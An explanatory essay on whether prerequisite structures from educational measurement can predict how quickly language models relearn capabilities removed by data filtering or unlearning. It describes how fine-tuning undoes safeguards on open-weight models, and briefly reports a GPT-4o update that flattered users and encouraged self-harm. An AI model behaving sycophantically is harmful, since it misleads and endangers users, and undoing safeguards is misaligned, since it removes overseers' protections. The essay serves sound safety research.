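# Can the prerequisite structure of a domain predict which filtered capabilities a language model quickly relearns?

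## What it means to filter out a capability and to relearn it

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It learns nearly all of its abilities from its training text, so a developer who does not want a model to help with dangerous virology, for example, can leave virology papers out of that text. If somebody later trains the model on the missing subject, some capabilities removed this way stay weak, while others come back after very little training. Researchers cannot yet predict which capabilities will come back quickly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the field's open problems.

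Models from education may help predict which capabilities a language model relearns quickly. Researchers who design tests and tutoring software have formal models of what a student must master before something else, and of what a student is ready to learn next. If language models learn in a similar way, a model should relearn a missing capability quickly when it still has all the prerequisites, and slowly when those are missing too.

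### Pretraining, fine-tuning, filtering and unlearning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The training program feeds it a very large corpus and, after each batch of text, adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on the pretrained model with a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers.

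Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, while their longest fine-tuning runs used 305 million, about 1/1,800 as many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

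Data filtering happens before any of this learning. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter dropped all flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filters can also act on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, kept whole documents but stopped the model from learning to predict the medical tokens in them. In one variant, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

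A filter removes text, so it removes a capability only to the extent that the model depended on that text to learn it. The model still learns what it can about the target domain from the remaining text, called the retained data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. Developers also design filters to spare neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine and keep biology, so their filtered models could still learn about cells and proteins, which a student of medicine needs to learn first.

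Unlearning, unlike filtering, starts with a model that has already learned the target domain. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update on target text, making the correct next token less probable. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on target text and holds it steady on everything else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard of success, which is that the treated model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the data. Unlearning therefore tries to imitate perfect filtering at a small fraction of the price. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, and those models were weaker than other public models of similar size.

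### Why public weights matter

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published the model's weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy of such a model can switch off the filters around it and fine-tune the model itself.

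Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to increase how much of both that takes. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights, above all fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language article on the same experiments by EleutherAI, the research group that led them, distinguishes this from tamper robustness, which would mean withstanding any amount of good data. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to achieve robustness. It calls a filtered model resistant if, after tampering, the model still scores lower in the target domain than an unfiltered model.

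Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real bottleneck, since the biology, chemistry and computer-security material they used had cost its makers over $200,000. This is a reason to measure relearning in tokens of expert text as well as hours of computing.

### Relearning cost

Relearning speed is measured by the amount of fine-tuning, in steps, tokens or compute, that a model needs to reach a stated level in the target domain. The figure means little unless the starting model, the fine-tuning data and the level to be reached are also given. Two studies of filtered models, *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), show that these figures can differ widely. *DETER* mainly studied a way of strengthening filtering and measured filtering alone for comparison.

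| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.03 billion weights, medicine filtered out | 6.9 billion weights, biology related to biological weapons filtered out |
| Fine-tuning data | Articles from PubMed, a medical database | Papers that include the sources of the exam's questions |
| Level | The unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed text | The unfiltered model's accuracy on a biology exam |
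| Outcome | Reached after 0.10 million tokens | Not reached after 305 million tokens |

The second budget is about 3,000 times the first, and this is a lower bound because the models had not caught up when the fine-tuning stopped. Differences in scale do not account for the gap, which is still more than a hundredfold when measured as a share of each model's pretraining tokens. The fine-tuning data were also similar, since both sets consist of biomedical papers. The level at which relearning was measured probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and layout, which takes little text, whereas an exam question usually needs a particular fact. But the studies differ in too many ways to settle this, and the two figures do not show that biology is 3,000 times harder to relearn than medicine.

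Studies also differ in which quantity they hold fixed. Glarou and Jaggi fix a performance level and count the training tokens needed to reach it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) does the same, defining recovery as the first checkpoint at which the fine-tuned model matches the unfiltered one on the chosen measure. Other researchers fix the amount of training and report the level the model reaches. If the model has not recovered by then, they know only that recovery takes more training than they used.

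### Three kinds of level

Loss on held-out text measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a passage of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it),

so a model that gives high probability to what actually comes next has a low loss. The measure moves smoothly, and it works on small models. Rathi and Radford tried exam questions on models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights and found even the unfiltered ones too weak for the scores to reveal anything. The drawback is that loss averages over everything in a passage, so a given value does not show which facts or skills the model has.

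Exam accuracy is closer to what people mean by knowledge. But guessing gets about 25% on a test with four choices, and a model can learn a fair amount before it scores above that.

A rate of behaviour measures how often a model does something. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After several kinds of tampering, they gave both models 250 harmful requests and had another model grade how far each answer complied. Attempting to comply, or writing an insult, requires little precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues call tendencies to do such things propensities, and suspect that filtering does little to suppress them. If they are right, a prerequisite model can predict less about propensities, because they have few prerequisites that a filter could remove.

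### WMDP-Bio, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

A public exam on how to make biological weapons would itself be a hazard, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead covers the precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-choice questions, and most work on filtering and unlearning in biology relies on it.

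Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They do not take a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Their design includes an informal argument that a model that loses prerequisite knowledge will also lose much of what builds on it. EleutherAI likewise describes the test's content as prerequisite knowledge. But the test yields only a single percentage, which does not show which prerequisites a model has.

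The test has a more basic weakness: test-takers can guess many of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They then showed three models the answer choices without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. They set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868 as a version that is harder to guess. Their own unfiltered model scored 73% on the guessable questions and 43% on the rest.

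This matters for measuring relearning because fine-tuning can raise a score by making a model better at spotting likely answers, without teaching it any biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiments, because scores often rose when they trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology. They also tested the models in a format that doesn't show the answer choices together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. The unfiltered model scored only 36% in this format.

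### Hidden or absent

Take a harmless subject. Two models have never seen any calculus. One knows algebra and the other does not. Both fail a calculus exam, and both then get the same textbook as fine-tuning data. Early in the book comes the slope of the curve *y* = *x*²:

((*x* + *h*)² − *x*²) / *h* = (2*xh* + *h*²) / *h* = 2*x* + *h*,

which approaches 2*x* as *h* shrinks to zero. Everything before the final step is algebra. The first model has one new idea to learn from this line. The second has to work out from the same line how to expand a square and cancel a factor, and a calculus textbook will not stop to explain either. If models learn as students are supposed to, the first should pass the exam after much less fine-tuning. Algebra would then be a prerequisite in the sense that educational theory makes precise with its knowledge spaces, which are families of the possible sets of things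 a learner may have mastered.

A third model learned calculus in pretraining and then went through unlearning, and it also fails the exam. It may recover fast too, but because the calculus is still in its weights and fine-tuning only has to make it usable again. Nobody could tell this model from the one that knows algebra and has never seen calculus by their exam scores alone.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with arithmetic. One model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Another, the oracle, learned only addition and subtraction. The researchers trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, then fine-tuned both on multiplication and division. The first model relearned these operations much faster than the oracle learned them. A network that started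 from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned them at about the oracle's pace. The results were similar when English was the retained language and Korean the removed one. Since all the models behaved alike before the fine-tuning, the first model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) suggests why such remnants last. Luo, Lee and colleagues taught small models an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules in their output, but their ability to interpret those rules in a passage faded only after many times more fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

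*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the distinction formally. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) is zero, which means that the weights after unlearning would have the same distribution whichever year was correct.

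Deeb and Roger argue that relearning time alone cannot show whether knowledge was hidden or removed, because there is no reliable baseline for how many steps each case should take. They instead unlearn a set of unrelated facts, fine-tune the model on some of them and test it on the rest. Fine-tuning on some of the facts cannot teach the model the others, so any that return were hidden. With the unlearning methods they tried, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. The test requires that no fact in it help with any other. This design excludes prerequisites, so a high score is evidence only of hidden knowledge.

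Filtered models are the better place to look for an effect of prerequisites, since they should never have had the knowledge. Consistent with this, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, a model whose knowledge they had suppressed after pretraining quickly recovered it, while the filtered models did not improve. But filters miss documents, and the French in GPT-2 shows that a model can learn from the little that gets through. A filtered model that recovers quickly may have known the prerequisites, or it may have already known some of the target domain. Quick recovery is therefore evidence for an effect of prerequisites only if the experiment can rule out that the model already knew some of the domain, and published experiments vary greatly in how well they can do so.

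## Theory: how educational measurement models prerequisites and knowledge states

Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne founded knowledge space theory in a 1985 paper. They were dissatisfied with standardized tests such as the SAT, an American college admission test, which give each student a numerical score. Two students with the same score may know quite different things. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015), which summarizes their later work, illustrates this with 37 topics from beginning algebra. There are 217 different combinations of exactly 25 topics that a student can have mastered, and a conventional test would presumably give all 217 the same score. A WMDP-Bio score has the same limitation, since models with different gaps in their knowledge can get the same score.

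Doignon and Falmagne proposed reporting the set of things a student has mastered, because that set also shows what the student is ready to learn next. Other researchers built models that infer mastery from error-prone answers or track it as it grows with practice. Predicting how quickly a language model relearns a capability would require modeling both prerequisites and learning speed, and each of the standard educational models covers at most one of these.

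### Items and knowledge states

An item is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, rather than one particular equation. All the items in a subject form its domain, *Q*. A knowledge state is a set of items that could be everything in the domain a student has mastered. The collection of states always includes the empty set, for a student who has mastered nothing, and *Q* itself.

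Prerequisites determine which sets can be states. Item *q* is a prerequisite of item *r* if every state that contains *r* also contains *q*. This is called the surmise relation, because a teacher who sees a student solve *r* can surmise that the student could also solve *q*.

Take four items from school arithmetic:

- *a*: adding whole numbers
- *b*: subtracting whole numbers
- *c*: multiplying whole numbers
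- *d*: long division

Suppose that *a* precedes *b* and *c*, since children usually meet subtraction as addition in reverse and multiplication as repeated addition. Both *b* and *c* precede *d*, because every step of a long division multiplies and then subtracts. Four items have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, and six of them are states:

∅, {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}.

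The set {*a*, *b*, *d*} is not a state, since a child in it could do long division without being able to multiply.

These six states form a knowledge space, which means that the union of any two states is also a state. For instance, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} combine to {*a*, *b*, *c*}. It is not obvious why knowledge should behave like this, and around 2002 Falmagne replaced the requirement with two conditions that are easier to justify. Learning smoothness means that a student can get from any state to any larger state containing it by mastering one item at a time. Learning consistency means that if a student can learn an item next, so can anyone who knows everything that student knows and more. A structure that meets both conditions, as the arithmetic example does, is called a learning space. Every learning space is also a knowledge space.

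Prerequisites rule out far more sets in larger domains. The 37 algebra topics have about 137 billion subsets, of which only 4,615 are states.

### Fringes, learning paths and depth

The outer fringe of a state *K* is the set of items that a student in that state can learn next:

outer fringe of *K* = {*q* not in *K* : *K* together with *q* is a state}.

Adding *c* to {*a*, *b*} gives the state {*a*, *b*, *c*}, while adding *d* gives {*a*, *b*, *d*}, which is not a state. The outer fringe of {*a*, *b*} is therefore {*c*}. The inner fringe contains the items that the student could have learned last, and for {*a*, *b*} it is {*b*}. Doignon and Falmagne prove that in a learning space the two fringes together identify the state, so software can report a state with hundreds of items as two much shorter lists.

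A learning path is an order in which a student can master the whole domain without leaving the permitted states. The arithmetic example has two paths, *a b c d* and *a c b d*, compared with 24 for its four items if there were no prerequisites.

Prerequisite depth is the number of links in the longest chain of prerequisites leading to an item. Addition has depth 0, subtraction and multiplication have depth 1, and long division has depth 2. An item's depth is the same for every learner, but the amount left to learn depends on what the learner has already mastered. A child in state {*a*, *b*, *c*} must learn one more item to master long division, and a child in state {*a*} must learn three. Data filtering changes what a model has mastered but not the depth of any item. A filtered model that has kept nearly all of a deep item's prerequisites may therefore have few items left to learn to master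 it.

### Alternative prerequisites

In the arithmetic example, every prerequisite is compulsory. In real subjects, students can often reach an item in more than one way, and knowledge spaces allow for this. One of Doignon and Falmagne's examples has ten algebra items, including graphing a line from its equation. Before they can graph the line, all students must be able to plot a point, add integers, multiply a decimal by a whole number and recognize equivalent fractions. They also need either experience in graphing integer functions or the ability to both multiply binomials and simplify quotients with exponents.

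A diagram with arrows from each prerequisite to the next item cannot express this "either". The states it produces are always closed under intersection as well as union, so the items that any two states share also form a state. But two students who learned to graph a line in the two different ways share only graphing a line and the four basic items, and nobody can be in that state. Doignon and Falmagne remark that closure under intersection makes little pedagogical sense.

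This matters for filtering because removing a prerequisite may not impair a skill that can be learned by another route. If a filter removed all text on graphing integer functions, a model could still have what it needs to learn to graph a line, if the two pieces of algebra remained. A diagram with only compulsory prerequisites would wrongly predict slow relearning here. An item's depth may also depend on which route the learner takes.

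### How ALEKS uses the theory

The best-known application is ALEKS (Assessment and Learning in Knowledge Spaces), online tutoring software that a team under Falmagne began developing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1994. Millions of students have used it. Its beginning algebra course has about 650 items and many millions of knowledge states. Its makers get the prerequisites from expert teachers and from earlier students' answers.

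An assessment starts by giving every possible state a probability. ALEKS then chooses an item that the student seems about equally likely to get right or wrong, because that answer will be the most informative. A right answer raises the probability of the states that contain the item, and a wrong answer raises the probability of the states that don't. After about 25 to 35 questions, most of the probability is usually on one state or a few similar ones. For large subjects, no computer could keep track of a probability for every state, so ALEKS divides the items into groups and runs linked assessments on all of them. After the assessment, the student chooses what to study from the outer fringe.

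Doignon and Falmagne report several tests of accuracy, most of them by Eric Cosyn and others at ALEKS. In one, ALEKS asked each student an extra question and did not use the answer in estimating the student's state. If the estimate is good, students should usually get the question right when its item is in their estimated state and wrong otherwise. Over 125,786 assessments, the correlation between having the item in the estimated state and answering correctly was 0.58 for all the questions pooled and 0.43 for the typical single question. When the researchers allowed for careless errors, the pooled correlation rose to 0.67.

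Doignon and Falmagne compare this 0.67 with an average of 0.36 for the questions on California's standard algebra test. The comparison favors ALEKS, because the California figure is an average over single questions, and pooling raised ALEKS's own correlation considerably. The California figure also differs in relating each answer to the student's total score. ALEKS's estimates predict answers to questions it has not used, but it is less clear how much better they predict them than an ordinary score does.

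The result closest to relearning is how often students learned a topic they chose from their outer fringe. In elementary school mathematics, the median estimated success rate was 93%, based on 1.94 million learning occasions. But ALEKS offers students only topics from the fringe, so there is no comparable success rate for topics further away. The figure also does not show how long the successful students took.

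The University of Illinois provided an outside test when it began using ALEKS in 2007 to place new students in mathematics courses. Withdrawals from three calculus courses fell by 49% to 67% in the first year, compared with 2006. By 2008 the reductions ranged from 19% to 81%. Better placement may not fully explain the drop, since students could also use ALEKS to fill gaps in their knowledge and then retake the placement test.

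### Inferring a state from answers

Students make careless mistakes and lucky guesses, so their answers do not reveal their states directly. The basic local independence model handles this by giving each item two error rates. The careless-error rate β is the probability that someone who has mastered the item answers wrongly. The lucky-guess rate η is the probability that someone who has not mastered it answers correctly. The model also assumes that, for a student in a given state, an error on one item does not change the chance of an error on another. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is then

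P(pattern) = Σ P(*K*) × P(pattern | *K*),

where the sum runs over all states *K*. P(pattern | *K*) is a product with one factor for each item: 1 − β for a mastered item answered correctly, β for a mastered item answered wrongly, η for an unmastered item answered correctly and 1 − η for an unmastered item answered wrongly.

Consider a child in state {*a*, *b*} who takes a test with one question on each of the four arithmetic items. Let the careless-error rate be 0.1 and the lucky-guess rate 0.2. The child should get the first two questions right and the last two wrong, and the probability of exactly this pattern is

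0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184.

So the child's answers match the true state only about half the time.

A teacher has to work in the other direction, from the answers to the state. Suppose all six states were equally likely before the test. If the child's answers are right, right, wrong, wrong, Bayes' rule gives {*a*, *b*} a probability of 69%. The next most likely state is {*a*}, at 15%, which would mean the child got the subtraction right by guessing. If the lucky-guess rate were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same answers would give {*a*, *b*} a probability of 45%.

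A guess rate that high is realistic for language models, which can get about half of WMDP-Bio right without seeing the questions. Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple choice because in practice lucky guesses make the estimated state nearly useless. ALEKS rarely uses it, and when it does, it offers so many options that a guess is very unlikely to be right. Tricks such as picking the longest answer can also violate the independence assumption, because models that use the same trick will tend to get the same unmastered questions right.

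### Cognitive diagnosis models

In a knowledge space the items are the problem types themselves. Cognitive diagnosis models add a layer of concepts behind the questions, since one question often needs several concepts and one concept helps with many questions. A table called the Q-matrix records which question requires which concepts. For arithmetic it might look like this, with 1 for a concept that the question requires:

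| Question | Adding | Subtracting | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 83 − 56 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 × 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 156 ÷ 12, by long division | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest widely used model of this kind is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". For student *i* and question *j*,

P(right) = 1 − *s*ⱼ if student *i* has every concept that question *j* requires, and *g*ⱼ otherwise.

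Here *s*ⱼ is the chance of a slip and *g*ⱼ is the chance of a correct guess. A student who can subtract but not multiply has the same chance of answering 156 ÷ 12 correctly as a student who can do neither, because the question requires both concepts. Researchers can estimate which concepts each student has by fitting the model to many students' answers.

The Q-matrix records which concepts each question uses. This need not match the order in which people can learn the concepts, so the Q-matrix is not a list of prerequisites. Ordinary DINA allows all eight combinations of the three concepts in the table, including knowing multiplication without knowing addition.

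The attribute hierarchy method, developed by Jacqueline Leighton, Mark Gierl and Steve Hunka at the University of Alberta, adds the missing order among concepts, which it calls attributes. Analysts first decide which attributes depend on which others, then design questions to fit. One published hierarchy for ratios and algebra has nine attributes that all build on basic arithmetic. It allows 58 combinations of attributes, including the empty one, out of the 512 that would be possible if the attributes were independent. If an analyst treats the attributes as items, these 58 combinations form a knowledge space.

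The method also provides a check on whether the assumed order fits a particular person's answers. For every question answered correctly, the hierarchical consistency index looks at the questions that need only some or all of the same attributes, and counts how many of those the person got wrong:

index = 1 − 2 × (number of such errors) / (number of comparisons).

The index ranges from −1 to 1, and analysts regard values above 0.7 as a good fit. Suppose a test has one question for each of the four arithmetic items, and each question also requires the item's prerequisites. A child who gets only the addition question wrong has answered three questions correctly. These give five comparisons, three of which involve the wrong answer on addition. The index is 1 − 6/5 = −0.2, so either the child made a careless mistake or the assumed order is wrong for this child. The order may also be wrong for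 a language model, because teachers worked it out by watching people. Researchers have begun to diagnose language models concept by concept after unlearning.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

All these models describe a student at one moment. Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1995 to follow a student through a series of practice problems. It treats each skill separately, as either mastered or not, and uses four parameters:

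- the probability that the student already knows the skill at the start
- the probability *t* of learning the skill at each practice opportunity
- the probability *s* of a slip
- the probability *g* of a lucky guess

Let *p* be the current probability that the student knows the skill. After a correct answer, it becomes

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*].

The student may also have learned something from the problem, so the probability before the next problem is *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*. With *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.1, *g* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.2, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.75, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.80. After a wrong answer, the same two steps give 0.26.

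The parameter *t* is a learning speed. A student who does not know the skill needs an average of 1/*t* opportunities to learn it, which is five here. In the standard version, skills do not affect one another, so a student who cannot subtract learns long division with the same probability *t* as one who can.

| Model | Prerequisites | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge space | Yes | No |
| Basic local independence model | Yes, through its list of states | No |
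| DINA | No | No |
| Attribute hierarchy method | Yes | No |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | No | Yes, separately for each skill |

### What an order of mastery leaves out

A knowledge space does not record how many separate facts an item contains or how much practice each fact needs, which is a serious gap for predictions about subjects with many facts, such as biology. For example, someone who can read can learn the capital of France in a few seconds. Learning the capital of every country takes much longer, although it requires no further prerequisites. If an analyst makes each of these an item, both have the same depth and both are on the outer fringe of anyone who can read.

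Depth also depends on how finely the analyst divides the subject. Splitting subtraction into subtraction with and without borrowing could add a link to the chain that leads to long division, without giving children anything more to learn. Depths in two subjects are comparable only if the analysts used items of about the same size.

Leaving out an item can mislead in the other direction. Doignon and Falmagne prove that any subset of the items in a learning space also forms a learning space. This is useful for making short tests, but it means that the structure alone does not reveal a missing prerequisite. Suppose an analyst forgets multiplication. The remaining items, *a*, *b* and *d*, still form a learning space, in which a child who can add and subtract has long division on the outer fringe. But the child may be unable to multiply, and would then find long division much harder than the analyst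 expects. The same could happen with a public test that covers only part of what a language model needs to know.

These models also treat mastery as all or nothing, so someone has to decide how much practice or accuracy counts as mastery. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues say that tutoring software uses a separate set of rules for this, and they study how the choice of threshold affects later forgetting. A knowledge space does not model forgetting, because its learning paths only add items.

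Psychologists have long described learning speed with separate equations. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* cites a classic one by Newell and Rosenbloom, *Y* = *aX*^(−*b*), in which *Y* is the error rate after *X* practice trials, *a* is the difficulty of the skill and *b* is its learning rate. Two skills with the same prerequisites can have learning rates of 0.5 and 0.25. Halving the error rate then takes four times as much practice for the first skill and sixteen times as much for the second.

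### How much do learning rates vary?

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, measured learning speed on a large scale. They analysed 1.3 million answers from 27 sets of data on students using tutoring software, online courses and educational games. The courses ran from elementary school to college and covered mathematics, science and language. For student *i* and skill *k*, after *T* earlier practice opportunities, their model is

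log-odds of a correct answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ)*T*.

The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second is the learning rate, which has the same three parts. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and learning in the model is a straight line on this scale.

Students began with about 65% of answers correct and gained roughly 2.5 percentage points per practice opportunity. They differed far more in initial knowledge than in learning rate. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) restates this result as the number of opportunities needed to reach 80% accuracy. A student at the lower quartile of initial knowledge needs about 13, and one at the upper quartile about 4. Students at the lower and upper quartiles of learning rate need about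 8 and 7.

Learning rates varied much more between skills than between students. The gap between the quartiles was 0.132 log-odds per opportunity for skills and 0.018 for students, with an average rate of 0.09. If the rates of skills lie symmetrically around that average, going from 65% to 80% accuracy takes about 5 opportunities on a skill at the upper quartile and about 32 on one at the lower quartile. This calculation is rough because it uses medians across very different courses, but it suggests that predicting learning time requires knowing which skill is involved, and a knowledge space does not include learning rates. Missing prerequisites might explain part of the variation, because the model has no term for them, so a skill that many students were unready for would appear to be slow to learn.

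Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by Carnegie Learning, where all three work. In the five topics with enough skills to compare, learning rates again varied less between students than between skills. The researchers caution that the statistical model is new and that some of its other estimates were very uncertain on their data.

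Critics have focused on the claim that students learn at similar rates. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, argues that the rates are less alike than the word "astonishing" implies. The reported medians do imply that a student at the upper quartile gains about 22% more per opportunity than one at the lower quartile. Skycak also objects that the model ignores what students learn from the lesson before practice begins. A student who learns most of the topic from the lesson and needs few problems can have the same measured rate as one who learns little from it and needs many.

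Lee and colleagues tested how much the estimated variation in students' learning rates depends on which answers are analyzed. Practice sequences, each consisting of one student's attempts at one skill, vary greatly in length. In one college course, the 16% that were longer than ten attempts contained 80% of the answers. When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts in each sequence, the estimated variation in learning rates grew in 18 of 20 datasets, by a median of 118%, while the variation in initial knowledge hardly changed. One likely reason is that people learn fastest at the beginning, so fitting a straight line to a long sequence hides early differences. These results greatly weaken the claim that all students learn at nearly the same rate. They do not test the variation between skills, which matters more for relearning.

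The setting also limits the result. Carvalho explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the students answered questions and got immediate feedback, which are favourable conditions for learning. Students who only read the material might differ more.

College chemistry uses a good deal of mathematics, and students with weak mathematics fail it more often. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a follow-up in chemistry, looks at this prerequisite directly, using more than 612,000 student interactions with an online general chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with better preparation in mathematics started higher on the mathematical topics but improved at almost the same rate as the others. This is some evidence against the idea that prerequisites speed up learning, but it does not refute it, because students who enrol in college chemistry know at least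 some mathematics, and knowing none might have a quite different effect.

### From students to language models

It is a conjecture that a filtered model will quickly relearn the capabilities on its outer fringe. Even for students, the ALEKS evidence shows only that they usually succeed on fringe topics, and it includes no comparison group or measure of speed. Language models also may not depend on the same prerequisites as people. A model in pretraining reads arithmetic and calculus in no particular order, and it may learn to answer some calculus questions from patterns in the text without the algebra a student would use.

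Fine-tuning also differs from a lesson on one item because it can teach many items at once. A textbook used as fine-tuning data may supply some of the missing prerequisites along with the target, so a model several steps away could reach the target in a single run. The amount of training needed would depend on how much the book explains. Fine-tuning can also remove knowledge, as it did in Luo and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar, whereas the steps in a learning path only add it.

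The research on learning rates suggests a more careful version of the conjecture. In Koedinger and colleagues' model, the practice needed to reach a given level is

*T* = (target level − starting level) / learning rate,

with both levels in log-odds. Retained prerequisites could lower relearning cost by raising the starting level, by raising the learning rate, or both. The chemistry students gained mainly in their starting level. If filtered models are like them, a model that has kept the prerequisites should already do better before any fine-tuning, and then improve at about the same rate as one that has not. Loss on held-out text would be more likely to show such a head start than a multiple-choice exam.

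## How prerequisite relations and their depth are estimated

Working out a learner's outer fringe requires knowing the prerequisites. Assuming them was enough for four arithmetic items. For a whole subject, researchers estimate them by asking experts, searching students' answers for patterns, or analyzing textbooks and encyclopedia articles. They have tried these methods mainly on school subjects, language learning and computer science. The results describe what people seem to need to learn first, or what writers explain first. Some researchers measure skill graphs directly on neural networks to find out what the networks need to learn first.

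### Asking experts

An expert could say for every pair of items whether one is a prerequisite of the other. For Doignon and Falmagne's 37 algebra topics, that would take 37 × 36 = 1,332 answers. Mathieu Koppen and Jean-Paul Doignon published a more systematic procedure in 1990, in which the expert imagines a student who fails every item in some set *A* and says whether that student would almost certainly also fail another item, *q*.

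If *A* contains a single item, a yes means that this item is a prerequisite of *q*. Larger sets can reveal alternative prerequisites. In the algebra example, students can reach graphing a line either through graphing integer functions or through two other skills, one of which is multiplying binomials. If *A* contains only graphing integer functions, the expert should answer no, because a student who fails at that might still be able to graph a line. If *A* also contains multiplying binomials, the expert should answer yes, because a student who fails at both has neither route.

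The answers determine which sets of items can be states. For every yes, a state that contains *q* must also contain at least one item from *A*. The sets that meet all these conditions form a knowledge space because the union of any two of them also meets the conditions. If the union contains *q*, then one of the two sets contains *q* and therefore an item from *A*, which is also in the union.

Sets of two items would add 23,310 questions for the 37 topics, but a program can infer many of the answers. For example, if failing addition implies failing multiplication, and failing multiplication implies failing long division, then failing addition implies failing long division, so the program can skip that question.

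Such inferences also spread mistakes. Suppose the expert wrongly says that children who cannot multiply cannot subtract. The four arithmetic items then form a single chain: adding, multiplying, subtracting, long division. The structure no longer includes the state in which a child can only add and subtract, and the depth of long division rises from 2 to 3.

One way to check experts' judgments is to compare them with each other. In *Prerequisite-Driven Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2018), Chen, Lu and colleagues had two experts mark the prerequisites in each of five sets of school data, covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and geography. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is close agreement, but each set had only 19 to 45 concepts. Kappa also cannot detect mistakes that both experts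 make, for example because they have taught from the same curriculum.

### Finding patterns in students' answers

If subtraction is a prerequisite of long division, hardly anyone should get long division right and subtraction wrong. Boolean analysis, which Claude Flament introduced in the 1970s, searches answers for if-then rules that hold for everyone apart from random errors. One such method, item tree analysis, which Jan van Leeuwe published in 1974, counts the people who contradict the rule for each pair of items and accepts the rule if the count is within a chosen tolerance. The analyst tries several tolerances, discards those for which the accepted rules are not transitive, and keeps the one whose rules best reproduce the correlations between the items.

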